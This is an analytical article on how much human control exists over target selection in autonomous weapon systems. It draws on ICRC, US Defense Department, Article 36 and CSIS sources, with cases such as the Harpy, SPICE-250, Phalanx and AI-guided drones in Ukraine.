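# Human control over lethal targeting in autonomous weapon systems

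## Where people and machines act in an attack

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, such as mines and the automatic guns that protect warships from incoming missiles. Newer designs move through an area in search of targets. Some armies also use software that proposes targets for people to approve, sometimes faster than those people can check them. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much of an attack a person must control, partly because an attack involves many decisions and people who speak of "the decision" often mean different ones.

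A pilot may watch a military vehicle through a drone's camera for some time and then steer the drone onto it. Software may help her keep the vehicle in view, but she chooses the target and when to attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, reports that remotely piloted drones generally worked this way at the time. The aircraft automated some of the acquiring and tracking, but as far as outsiders could tell, operators kept the decision to select and attack targets.

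The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. The international lawyer Aurel Sari describes its flight in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any target is. It orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares the signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a confirmed match. It aborts if the radar stops emitting.

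The pilot chose the vehicle as a target, perhaps with her commander. It is harder to say who chose the radar. People decided that active hostile radars were military objectives, assembled the library, set how confident a match had to be, and sent the munition to that area, but nobody picked out this particular radar. Sari calls that missing step individuation. He notes that a commander can be right that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

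### The targeting cycle

Armed forces normally spread the choice of a target over many people and several days. In NATO's planned cycle, as Sari describes it, political guidance determines which sets of targets staff may consider. Analysts then locate and characterise candidates, others test the intelligence, and a validation step determines whether each candidate is a lawful military objective. Staff nominate and rank the validated targets. Immediately before the attack, the crew must obtain positive identification, which means confirming that what they are about to strike is the target the staff validated.

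According to the U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, an order for air operations usually covers 24 hours, and staff spend the preceding 72 to 96 hours preparing it, so about five orders are in progress at any one time. Once the joint commander has approved the missions, authority to engage passes down to the operators who fly them.

Unplanned targets go through a faster version of the planned targeting cycle, which the U.S. Air Force calls dynamic targeting. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Air Force holds that these steps differ from the planned cycle only in timing, though staff may have minutes to complete all six and may run several at once. The table lists the steps alongside the points where a person can intervene, with the Harpy for comparison.

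| Step | What happens | Where a person can decide, veto or abort | The Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Commanders set aims, permitted target types and rules of engagement; planners choose weapon, area and time | Drop a target from the list; narrow the target type, area or duration; decline to launch | People define the radars, the required match and the area |
| Find | Sensors or analysts detect a possible target | Choose where to look; dismiss the detection | The munition searches for emissions |
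| Fix | Staff locate and identify the object | Withhold positive identification | The munition compares the signal with its library |
| Track | Sensors keep the object in view | Call off the attack if the situation changes | The munition follows the signal and aborts if it stops |
| Target | Staff validate the target, choose a weapon, weigh civilian harm and seek approval | Refuse, wait, or choose another weapon | No human step after launch; people did this work in advance for a class of radars |
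| Engage | The operator fires, or steers the weapon in | Hold fire; with some weapons, divert or abort in flight | The munition dives |
| Assess | Staff examine the damage, including harm to civilians | Recommend or refuse another strike | Staff need another sensor, since the munition has destroyed itself |

The U.S. Air Force identifies an object by determining whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what its crew intends. Validating it as a target also requires checking whether attacking it would still serve the commander's aims, whether its location is accurate, and whether the attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A sensor match is useful for answering some of these questions but nearly useless for others.

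NATO allies disagree on where positive identification belongs in the targeting process. Italy attached a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), stating that crews acquire positive identification during the execution phase only in dynamic targeting, in the "fix" step. Sari places it right before engagement in the planned cycle too. An early identification must still be correct when the weapon arrives, so tracking matters more than its place in the middle of the list of targeting steps suggests.

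The last step, assessment, can start the cycle again, so someone who misreads the results of the first strike can cause a second. Under American joint doctrine, assessment should produce estimates of the damage, how well the munition worked and the harm to civilians, along with a recommendation on whether to attack again (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018).

Even when people run an attack, they make some of the decisions beforehand. For fleeting targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance. They also advise giving the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crews. The pilot therefore works within choices that others made earlier, but unlike the Harpy, she can still look at the vehicle and decline to attack.

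Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that any analysis of human control should start from the whole targeting process, because that is where people exercise it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, follow this approach and sort the human role into strategic, operational and tactical levels, each of which may influence the others. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, also starts from the targeting process and concludes that weapons that carry out targeting tasks without direct human input can be lawful in many situations, provided the state follows steps like NATO's and people still decide when and how to use the weapon under the conditions at the time.

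In its May 2021 position, the ICRC stressed that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. This is consistent with Roorda's description, but the two disagree about whether a decision on target type, area and duration can replace a decision on the specific object. That seems most plausible for a short mission against something as distinctive as an air-defence radar, and less plausible as the area grows, the hours pass and the target starts to resemble things that civilians own. The ICRC calls for limits, set before launch, on target types, duration, geographical scope and situations of use, and for effective supervision afterwards. UNIDIR, the UN disarmament research institute that published Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's framework, noted that most participants in the debate want more than the possibility of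 calling off an attack at the final moment.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and advisory

Diplomats debating human control focus on selecting and attacking targets, which they call the critical functions. In 2014, the ICRC also listed acquiring and tracking targets as critical functions, but its later definitions include only selecting and attacking.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages one or more targets without human intervention, meaning that after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the force. The sensors may measure heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals, and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", the set of sensed conditions under which it will apply force. *Target profiles* (2019), by Richard Moyes of the British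 organisation Article 36, had earlier presented the same idea as a chain from sensors through analysis to force, with no person involved along the way.

The American wording is similar. The Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the original US policy, notes in his annotated copy of the current text, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), that this core definition has not changed since 2012. It includes weapons that a supervisor can override. The department's policy does not cover mines at all, whereas the ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. States meeting in Geneva have drafted their own characterisation, which adds the verb "identify".

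The American text defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon may still detect and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already selected, time the shot, and steer itself during the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). A "fire and forget" missile also qualifies if crews follow procedures that make it very likely that its seeker will find only the targets they selected.

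The classification therefore depends on the meaning of "specific". The department added a definition in 2023, which Scharre considers the most significant clarification in the new text. A specific target group can be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a particular model of tank. An operator who sends a missile after one formation of tanks has therefore selected its targets. If she sends the same missile to attack any tank of a given model within an area, the missile selects the targets. The Harpy is autonomous by this test because "hostile radars over there" describes a class of targets rather than a specific group.

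Neither definition covers decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose targets or options but formally leave the decision to attack with a person. The ICRC does not treat such a system as an autonomous weapon if a person makes the decision, even if its output goes directly to a weapon. This distinction depends on someone actually deciding, but the definition does not require that person to have had time to think.

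### In, on and out of the loop

Much writing on the subject reduces all this to three phrases. A person is in the loop if she must approve each attack, on the loop if she can only supervise and veto, and out of the loop if she has no part after activation. The phrases correspond roughly to the American categories of semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and autonomous weapons without a supervisor. The Defense Department defines operator-supervised weapons as those whose operators can intervene and stop engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur.

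The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are adequate shorthand, but they apply to a whole weapon a description that is true of only one step in its use. With a fire-and-forget missile, a person is in the loop when selecting the target but has usually left it by the time the seeker switches on. The Harpy is labelled "out of the loop", although its crew made decisions about target type and area. An automatic ship's gun is labelled "on the loop", and its operator can watch and intervene but does not make those decisions for each incoming missile.

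The same weapon can also fit more than one label, depending on its mode. The ICRC describes a South Korean sentry gun, the Samsung SGR-A1, that apparently has two modes. In one, it identifies a target and signals a remote operator, who authorises the attack. In the other, it selects and attacks targets by itself. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, and Patriot, the US Army's land-based one, also have modes with different degrees of autonomy. An outsider who knows a weapon's model may therefore not know which mode its crew used on a given day.

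The control a veto gives is also limited by the time and information the operator has. The term "on the loop" covers both someone who has seconds to stop an interception, based on a symbol on a screen, and someone who has ten minutes and a clear picture of the situation.

### Autonomy, artificial intelligence and remote control

Autonomy in the critical functions does not require artificial intelligence. A pressure-fused mine has none, and the ICRC says an autonomous weapon may be technically rudimentary. A weapon can also use AI for navigation or surveillance while a person picks every target. At the ICRC's 2014 meeting, one speaker proposed reserving "autonomous" for machines that reason with probabilities and calling rule-following ones "automatic", though he expected future systems to mix the two. Neither the American nor the ICRC definition makes this distinction. AI still matters to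 the argument because a system that works opaquely, or changes its behaviour after activation, is harder for its user to predict.

Remote control is also distinct from autonomy. A remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its operator, as the Turkish outlet Anews notes in a primer, though people often assume drones are autonomous because they have no crew aboard. The X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft, could take off, fly and land by itself under an operator's supervision, but none of these functions involves choosing a target. An Aegis ship can run its defences in an autonomous mode even with its whole crew on board.

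### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties fight an armed conflict, already applies to all these weapons. Three of its rules come up throughout the debate.

Under the rule of distinction, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction or capture must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building can therefore gain or lose its protection within a day. The parties also may not attack people who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless.

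The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker therefore has to predict the harm and weigh it against the advantage, which requires knowing what is near the target.

Precautions are duties to take care before an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful (target verification) and take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

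### From mines to a policy

Mines and automatic ship defences are the two old kinds of autonomous weapon. Both apply force when a sensor reading meets a condition. A mine may lie unsupervised for years and explode under whoever triggers it, and the humanitarian consequences led states to ban anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997. Automatic defences fire guns or interceptors at missiles, shells and aircraft, usually with an operator watching, and they drew much less opposition. Phalanx, a 20 mm gun system on American ships, detects, tracks and attacks incoming targets by itself. The ICRC found that by 2014 many countries used weapons of this kind to defend ships or ground installations.

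The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011. On 21 November 2012 the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, which called for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and set up a senior review for certain weapons. It exempted supervised defences of crewed bases and vehicles from this review, provided they did not select people as targets.

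Non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and British campaigners proposed "meaningful human control" as a standard the same year. *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons* also dates to 2013 the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's first call on states and the start of the process in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Government experts first met there in 2014. The International Committee of the Red Cross then knew of only two states with a public policy on autonomous weapons, the United States and the United Kingdom. The British policy ruled out the "autonomous release of weapons". In November 2026, the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years.

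## How a weapon selects its own target

Before people launch a weapon that will find its own targets, they have to write its target profile, using only features that its sensors can measure. They also decide where the weapon may search, for how long, and how closely an object must match the profile before the weapon attacks it (the confidence threshold). After launch, the weapon attacks if it finds a close enough match within its permitted area and time. Otherwise it keeps searching until its time runs out.

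A profile can contain only what the sensor can detect. Moyes's paper for Article 36 uses mines as the simplest case. An anti-personnel mine that explodes under anything heavier than 10 kg will explode under a soldier, a child or a cow. An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kg won't explode under most people who walk over it, but it will explode under a tractor as well as a tank. A weapon programmed with the sounds of individual enemy ships has a much narrower profile that few other objects will match.

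A weapon with a narrow profile will miss real targets whose readings differ slightly from the expected ones. A looser profile catches more of them, but also things that nobody meant to attack. The confidence threshold involves the same trade-off. Someone has to choose between these errors before any target is in view.

### Radar signatures: the Harpy

The Harpy's profile is its library of hostile radar signals. People compile the library, set the threshold and choose where the munition will orbit, but the munition selects which radar to attack and when. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls the Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the sales brochure *HARPY* (2025).

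*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the longer paper behind Sari's Lieber Institute article, places the Harpy at the conservative end of automated targeting for two reasons. First, the commander has approved attacks on active hostile radars, and the seeker detects the emission that puts a radar in that category. Second, the munition dives as soon as it confirms a match, so it does not have to track one object among many over time.

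Published figures for how long the Harpy can search differ. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists an endurance of nine hours and a range of 200 km, while a Brookings Institution article that Sari quotes gives two and a half hours of searching. Both times are long compared with the flight of HARM, an American anti-radiation missile. According to the Brookings article, a person directs HARM, and the missile has only a short flight in which to find its target.

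Later versions leave more to the machine. Watts and Bode report that operators can program the Harpy NG to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen area if it cannot find the designated target. The Mini Harpy carries a camera as well as a radar seeker. According to press reports that Watts and Bode collected, it can attack emitting radars by itself, but a person guides it when it uses the camera against a non-emitting target. In *MINI HARPY* (2025), however, IAI advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets of all types. If that includes targets found by camera, the Mini Harpy no longer has the feature that made its larger relative conservative. The advertisement is weak evidence of how armies use the weapon, and Watts and Bode cannot tell which advertised functions armed forces have fielded.

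### Learned images: the SPICE-250

The SPICE-250 is a bomb with deployable wings, made by the Israeli company Rafael, that an aircraft can release up to 100 km from its target. It recognises targets by their appearance. *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019) relays the company's account of an attack. During the flight, the pilot selects a type of target and allocates a target to each bomb. The bombs navigate to the vicinity of their targets and then switch to automatic target recognition. Each one homes in on its target either autonomously or with a person in the loop.

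In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), Rafael marketing executive Gideon Weiss described how the bomb identifies its target. Before the mission, staff load three-dimensional models of the target into the bomb. Its software uses them to distinguish, for example, the target convoy from other vehicles it has learned to ignore. Users set the recognition probabilities. A two-way data link lets them abort the attack or redirect the bomb until a few seconds before impact.

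It is less clear who selects the target. If the pilot assigns a bomb to a particular convoy, the software only has to find again a target that a person chose, and the bomb is semi-autonomous under the American definition. If she gives it only a type of vehicle and an area, the bomb selects the target. C4ISRNET asked Weiss whether the bomb would pick another target if it could not find the one a person had selected. He replied that this was a matter for users' policies and rules of engagement, and that Rafael might add automatic selection of a secondary target if customers wanted it. The same bomb could therefore count as semi-autonomous or not, depending on its software and its user's orders.

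Sari considers a more demanding case in which a bomb of this kind searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions are unknown. The case is hypothetical, and he does not report that any air force has used the SPICE-250 this way. People would still approve the two categories, build the profiles, set the threshold and decide which category has priority. The software would detect and classify vehicles, rank those that qualified, divide the attack among them and track a chosen vehicle until impact.

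Relying on images makes this task riskier than the Harpy's, even if both weapons have equally strict thresholds. Artillery pieces usually share certain visual features, but an object can have those features without being artillery. If the software uses machine learning, its developers may also be unable to list the features it relies on. Article 36 points out that an object that triggers a false match may look nothing like the target to a person. A commander then has little basis for guessing which civilian vehicles are in danger.

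The timing of the learning also matters. Rafael describes a bomb that learns a target's characteristics before the strike, and Weiss said that images recorded during earlier launches would be used in later updates. Sari is concerned about a system that adjusts its own profiles or thresholds, because it would be remaking a legal judgment that people had already made. Article 36 proposes prohibiting changes to a profile during use but allowing them between uses if the state has approved the new profile and the commander understands it.

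### Fast incoming objects: close-in defences

Phalanx, the automatic gun on American warships, can recognise its targets more easily than either of the Israeli weapons can. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it fires at anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft that have got through the fleet's other defences, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Few civilian objects approach a warship in this way. People decide to install the gun, when to switch it to automatic operation, and what counts as a threat, while its computer determines which object to fire at and when to start and stop.

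The Federation of American Scientists notes that the system also provides for manual override, but the supervisor has to use it quickly. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the rate of fire the Navy gives for missiles and aircraft, the gun would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds.

Armies protect bases with a similar system called C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar). A speaker at a 2016 ICRC expert meeting explained that the commander decides when to activate it, watches it operate and can stop an attack at any time. Its computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out "engagement zones" where the system may fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves. When participants asked whether the system was too fast for people to intervene, a speaker answered that it operated only for limited periods. Limiting those periods reduces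 how often a mistake can happen, but it does not give the operator more time to stop one.

At the same meeting, one speaker reported that there had been no incidents of collateral damage in the previous 11 years, apparently referring to C-RAM. Another said that Iron Dome, an Israeli system that intercepts rockets, was almost 90% effective but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats. An interception rate measures how many real threats the system stops, so it doesn't help estimate how often the system would mistake an aircraft for a rocket.

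Trophy, a system that protects armoured vehicles, has a target profile based on behaviour. Its radar tracks an incoming munition, and it fires small metal balls only if its computer calculates that the munition would hit the vehicle. This calculation is very close to the reason for using force, which is to protect the vehicle from being hit.

The current version of Phalanx has an additional optical sensor and can also attack helicopters, drones and small, fast boats. All three have civilian counterparts, so the gun's supervisor probably matters more in a busy strait than in the open ocean.

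### What sensors cannot measure

Whether someone may lawfully attack an object depends on what it is, who is using it and for what purpose. A target profile instead uses measurements of heat, shape, sound or radio emissions, which are only a fallible proxy for legal status. Lawyers disagree about whether matching an object to a profile can satisfy the duty to verify a target.

An enemy can fool the weapon with a decoy. A dummy launcher with the right shape may match an image profile, and a transmitter that imitates a radar may match a library of signals. At best the attacker wastes a munition, but if the decoy is beside a house, the strike may kill the people inside. An enemy can also hide a real target from the weapon's sensors. A radar crew can make a Harpy abort by switching off the radar, which remains a military objective. Weiss acknowledged the problem for the SPICE-250, saying that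 its recognition must be "more agile than the enemy's ability to conceal" or to change tactics and appearance.

Civilian objects can match a weapon's target profile without anyone intending to deceive. Article 36 gives the example of a commander who wants to attack enemy armour with a weapon that seeks the heat of vehicle engines. If civilian vehicles are in the area, the weapon will attack them too, while working as designed. Testers could miss this if they tried the weapon only on armoured vehicles and then told commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles. Article 36 argues that testers need to establish everything that triggers the weapon, including things nobody wants to hit.

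People are harder still, because a person's legal status can change while the sensor readings stay the same. A soldier too badly wounded to fight is protected from attack, but he may wear the same uniform and give off the same heat as he did a minute earlier. Keeping civilians out of the area does not protect him. One speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting suggested that a machine could wait longer than a soldier for more signs before attacking a person. Waiting helps only if surrender or injury produces something the sensor can detect and the software can interpret. The same speaker doubted that anyone could ever predict how a machine would behave in a battle like Fallujah in 2004, where US Marines had to distinguish civilians from combatants in a split second.

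Some proposals would add profiles of things that a weapon must not attack, such as ambulances. Article 36 objects that many vehicles serve as ambulances without clear markings, and that armed groups might start to display a red cross if they learned that it stopped attacks. Most importantly, the law presumes that objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, but this design would protect only those that the software recognises. Commanders might also feel free to use the weapon in more places. Article 36 is less concerned about a ship's gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the setting is controlled and protected objects can appear in few ways.

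### Outside the conditions of the test

A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting explained that every autonomous weapon depends on a model of its operating environment. The weapon becomes unpredictable if it is used outside that environment or if the environment changes unexpectedly. When target recognition is learned, the model comes largely from the training data. Weiss told C4ISRNET that the more representative the data are of the target, the more robust recognition will be "in real life". Recognition will therefore be less robust where the data are unrepresentative, for instance because the enemy has draped netting over its vehicles or welded cages onto them.

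Rafael said that the SPICE-250 bomb was ready for delivery and that flight tests had proven its target recognition robust. The following year, FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence* reported that it was not yet operational. In its announcement, Rafael gave no recognition rate and did not describe the vehicles, weather or terrain in the tests. Without these details, outsiders cannot judge how well the recognition would work on a given battlefield. They would need to know how often the weapon recognises a real target and how often it mistakes something else for one, both measured in conditions like those of the planned attack.

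### Why the number of civilian vehicles matters

The share of a weapon's matches that are correct depends on how many real targets and civilian objects are in the area, as well as on how accurately the weapon recognises each. In an invented example, an area contains 10 rocket launchers and 2,000 civilian vehicles. A weapon recognises 95% of the launchers and mistakes only 1% of the civilian vehicles for launchers. On average it will match 9.5 launchers and 20 civilian vehicles, so only about 32% of its matches will be correct.

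The general formula is:

share of correct matches = (recognition rate × targets) ÷ (recognition rate × targets + false-match rate × civilian objects)

The weapon is identical in every row of the following table, and only the surroundings change.

| Launchers | Civilian vehicles | Launchers matched | Civilian vehicles matched | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |
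| 10 | 500 | 9.5 | 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 4.75 | 20 | 19% |
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

The bottom row may be the most troubling because, if the launchers have driven away by the time the weapon arrives, every match is a mistake, and the weapon's own readings may not show it. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% recognition in all five cases.

The result can be much worse in different surroundings. If the local lorries looked unlike anything in the test data, the false-match rate might rise from 1% to 5%. The weapon would then match 100 of the 2,000 civilian vehicles, and only about 9% of its matches would be correct. A stricter threshold would make a larger share of the matches correct, but the weapon would miss more launchers. If the threshold reduced recognition to 80% and false matches to 0.1%, the weapon would match eight of the ten launchers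 and two civilian vehicles, so 80% of its matches would be correct.

These figures are averages that treat every civilian vehicle as equally likely to be mistaken for a target. Real errors would probably cluster in particular models. If one common model of lorry resembles the launcher, the weapon might misidentify nearly every lorry of that model and hardly any other vehicle.

### Limits as a form of control

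A commander who moves the search from the area with 2,000 civilian vehicles to one with 100 raises the share of correct matches from about a third to nine-tenths, without altering the software. She has greatly changed what the weapon is likely to hit without choosing any individual target. This is the practical reason to treat limits on place, time and target type as a form of human control. Article 36 also links the number of civilian vehicles nearby to the chance of striking a military one.

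The longer a weapon searches, the more civilian vehicles it checks, because traffic keeps entering the area. Suppose that 100 civilian vehicles are there when the search begins and another 100 arrive every hour, while the 10 launchers stay put. If the weapon searches for nine hours and checks each vehicle once, it will check 1,000 civilian vehicles and wrongly match about 10 of them. The share of correct matches falls from 90% to 49%. During a long search, the commander's reasons for thinking that the area held launchers may also become outdated.

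A limit on target type can matter more than a limit on area or duration. Two thousand passing cars add little risk of a mistaken strike by a Harpy, because cars do not emit the air-defence radar signals it homes in on. An army that restricts its weapons to such distinctive targets can accept a larger search area than one that lets them search for trucks.

Article 36 would also have commanders control the number of strikes and the size of each explosion. In the area with 2,000 civilian vehicles, a weapon with one warhead that encounters vehicles in random order and attacks the first match will hit a civilian vehicle about two times in three. Ten strikes on different vehicles would hit about seven civilian ones.

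These limits depend on what the commander knows. A commander can draw a small box on a map without knowing how many vehicles are inside it, and Article 36 accepts that limits on area and duration do not by themselves provide adequate information. An army can instead try to control who enters the area. A rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires forces using certain landmines to mark the perimeter, monitor it and keep civilians out with fencing or other means. In practice, fences fall into disrepair, and the soldiers assigned to watch them sometimes have to flee.

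## Autonomous attack drones in the war in Ukraine

Limits on area and time matter most when nobody will see the target before the weapon strikes it. Most attack-drone pilots in Ukraine do see the target, because they typically fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, small expendable aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. A pilot who sees that a truck is the wrong one can turn the drone away, but only while a radio link carries the video and the pilot's commands. In this war, the link often fails just before the drone reaches its target.

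### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

Both armies jam drones by broadcasting strong signals on the frequencies they use. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described two Russian methods in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Portable jammers around valuable equipment cut the link between pilot and drone within about 200 to 300 metres, where the pilot makes the final approach. Larger installations disrupt links over much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

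Hills and buildings also block the link between drone and operator. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection by turning the antenna away from the satellite, according to УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. Operators told CSIS that signals may also arrive two or three seconds late. A truck moving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

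Pilots are also scarce. Unlike consumer drones, FPV drones do not stabilise themselves, so flying one takes long practice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) puts the crew for a single FPV strike at three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia. Software that flies the last stretch helps because it needs no link and a soldier can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

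### Keeping the pilot with a cable

An army can also keep a human pilot and avoid jamming by replacing the drone's radio link with a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds the thin cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the video and the commands. Jammers can't block these signals, so the pilot can watch the target and call off the attack until the moment of impact.

CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, however, that a long cable adds weight, reduces the explosive the drone can carry and limits how long it can fly. Ukrainian developers tested fibre-optic drones first, but Russia was the first to mass-produce them, as the Ukrainian communications specialist Serhii Beskrestnov complained in comments reported by Espreso.

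A pilot can therefore still control the last stage despite jamming, but this is more expensive and, at long range, perhaps impossible. The cable also doesn't solve the shortage of pilots, since each drone still needs one.

### The pilot picks the target and the drone finishes

In the most common form of delegation, software takes over only after the pilot has chosen a target. CSIS describes this process for the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. The pilot flies the drone to the area while watching its video. If the signal weakens on the way, she can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction while it passes through the jamming. Once she finds a target and confirms it by eye, she switches on the lock, and the drone flies itself into the point she selected. It continues even if the link is lost, but while the link lasts she can still adjust its course with a control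 stick, for instance towards thinner armour.

A $50 to $100 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law works in much the same way. The pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then follows the target's movement and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

The person still decides what to attack and when, so these drones are semi-autonomous under the American definition. Their use in combat is well documented on both sides. Their number is less certain. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that she thought the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, but she was estimating the military's goal rather than its actual purchases.

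Russia has put a simpler version on the Molniya, a fixed-wing foam and plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages, reportedly for about $300 each. Once an operator has locked on to a target, the drone's software follows a moving shape that contrasts with its background, and continues if the signal drops. Bondar reports that every mass-produced variant has a function of this kind, and that Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 in September 2025 alone. The software doesn't classify what it is following, so it wouldn't detect the change if the lock slipped from a military truck to a passing ambulance.

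The better-known Lancet, made by the Russian company ZALA Aero, costs roughly $50,000. In Bondar's reconstruction, people at a ground station select the target from a reconnaissance drone's video and pass its coordinates and image to the Lancet, although outsiders have sometimes treated it as an autonomous weapon. One operator said in an interview that he can then switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. ZALA has advertised improved target recognition, but when it publicised a Lancet strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

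### How often the drones hit

The most widely repeated claim about terminal guidance, that it raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, comes from the CSIS study. The study also gives more detailed figures for drones without it, based on interviews with frontline operators. The last column below is calculated from these rates.

| Drone and pilot | Reported success rate | Average drones per hit |
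|---|---|---|
| Small FPV drone, most missions | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Small FPV drone, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| Drone with terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

The numbers are at least consistent with the study's other claim, that crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But they don't come from a trial. CSIS gathered its evidence from Ukrainian officers, who want more of these drones, and from manufacturers, who sell them. Bondar is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, according to GZERO's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. The study gives no count of missions, and it is unclear whether a drone that crashed before its pilot could lock on to a target is counted among the guided drones' failures. A "hit" can also mean landing within a "reasonable radius", which is enough to strike a tank somewhere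 but not necessarily to destroy it.

The improvement depends on the skill of the pilot who would otherwise be flying. CSIS summarises it as three to four times, although its own ranges allow for 3.5 to eight times. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the gain is about 1.4 to 2.7 times, which is consistent with the idea that the software mostly makes up for a lack of training. Breaking Defense wrote of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" if half of Ukraine's drones had guidance, but at the CSIS rates, equipping half of a fleet of unchanged size would multiply its hits by about two to five.

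Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology programme, more recently reported that hits using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026 (РБК-Україна, *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль*, 2026). This figure counts hits, so it could have risen tenfold simply because crews used ten times as many guided drones. Brave1 also has an interest in reporting good results, because it exists to spread the technology and recommends products for purchase.

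Brave1 and the defence ministry also ran what they called the first large trial of guidance modules against moving ground targets. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on from more than 500 metres away and hit the target without the pilot touching the controls. A company passed if it hit at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven companies did. This is better evidence than interviews, but three attempts are too few to measure a success rate. A module that hit half the time would have a 50% chance of passing, and one that hit 70% of the time would have a chance of nearly 80%. The pass mark counted only hits on the intended target, so the results are little evidence of what the modules do when something else drives past.

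### The drone proposes and the pilot confirms

Target recognition software also helps the pilot before the lock. It scans the video and draws a box around anything it recognises, and the pilot accepts or ignores the suggestion. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, is about the size of a bar of soap and has a camera and a model trained on publicly available images. According to CSIS, it detects and locks on to targets from a kilometre away. The types it can identify include tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans.

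CSIS reports that recognition distances in combat grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre on average. In 2025 it described the technology as early-stage, and by mid-2026 as routine in Ukraine. 24 Канал reports in *Б'ють на 2000 кілометрів* that the Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard uses drones whose software helps detect a target, lock on to it and follow it to impact.

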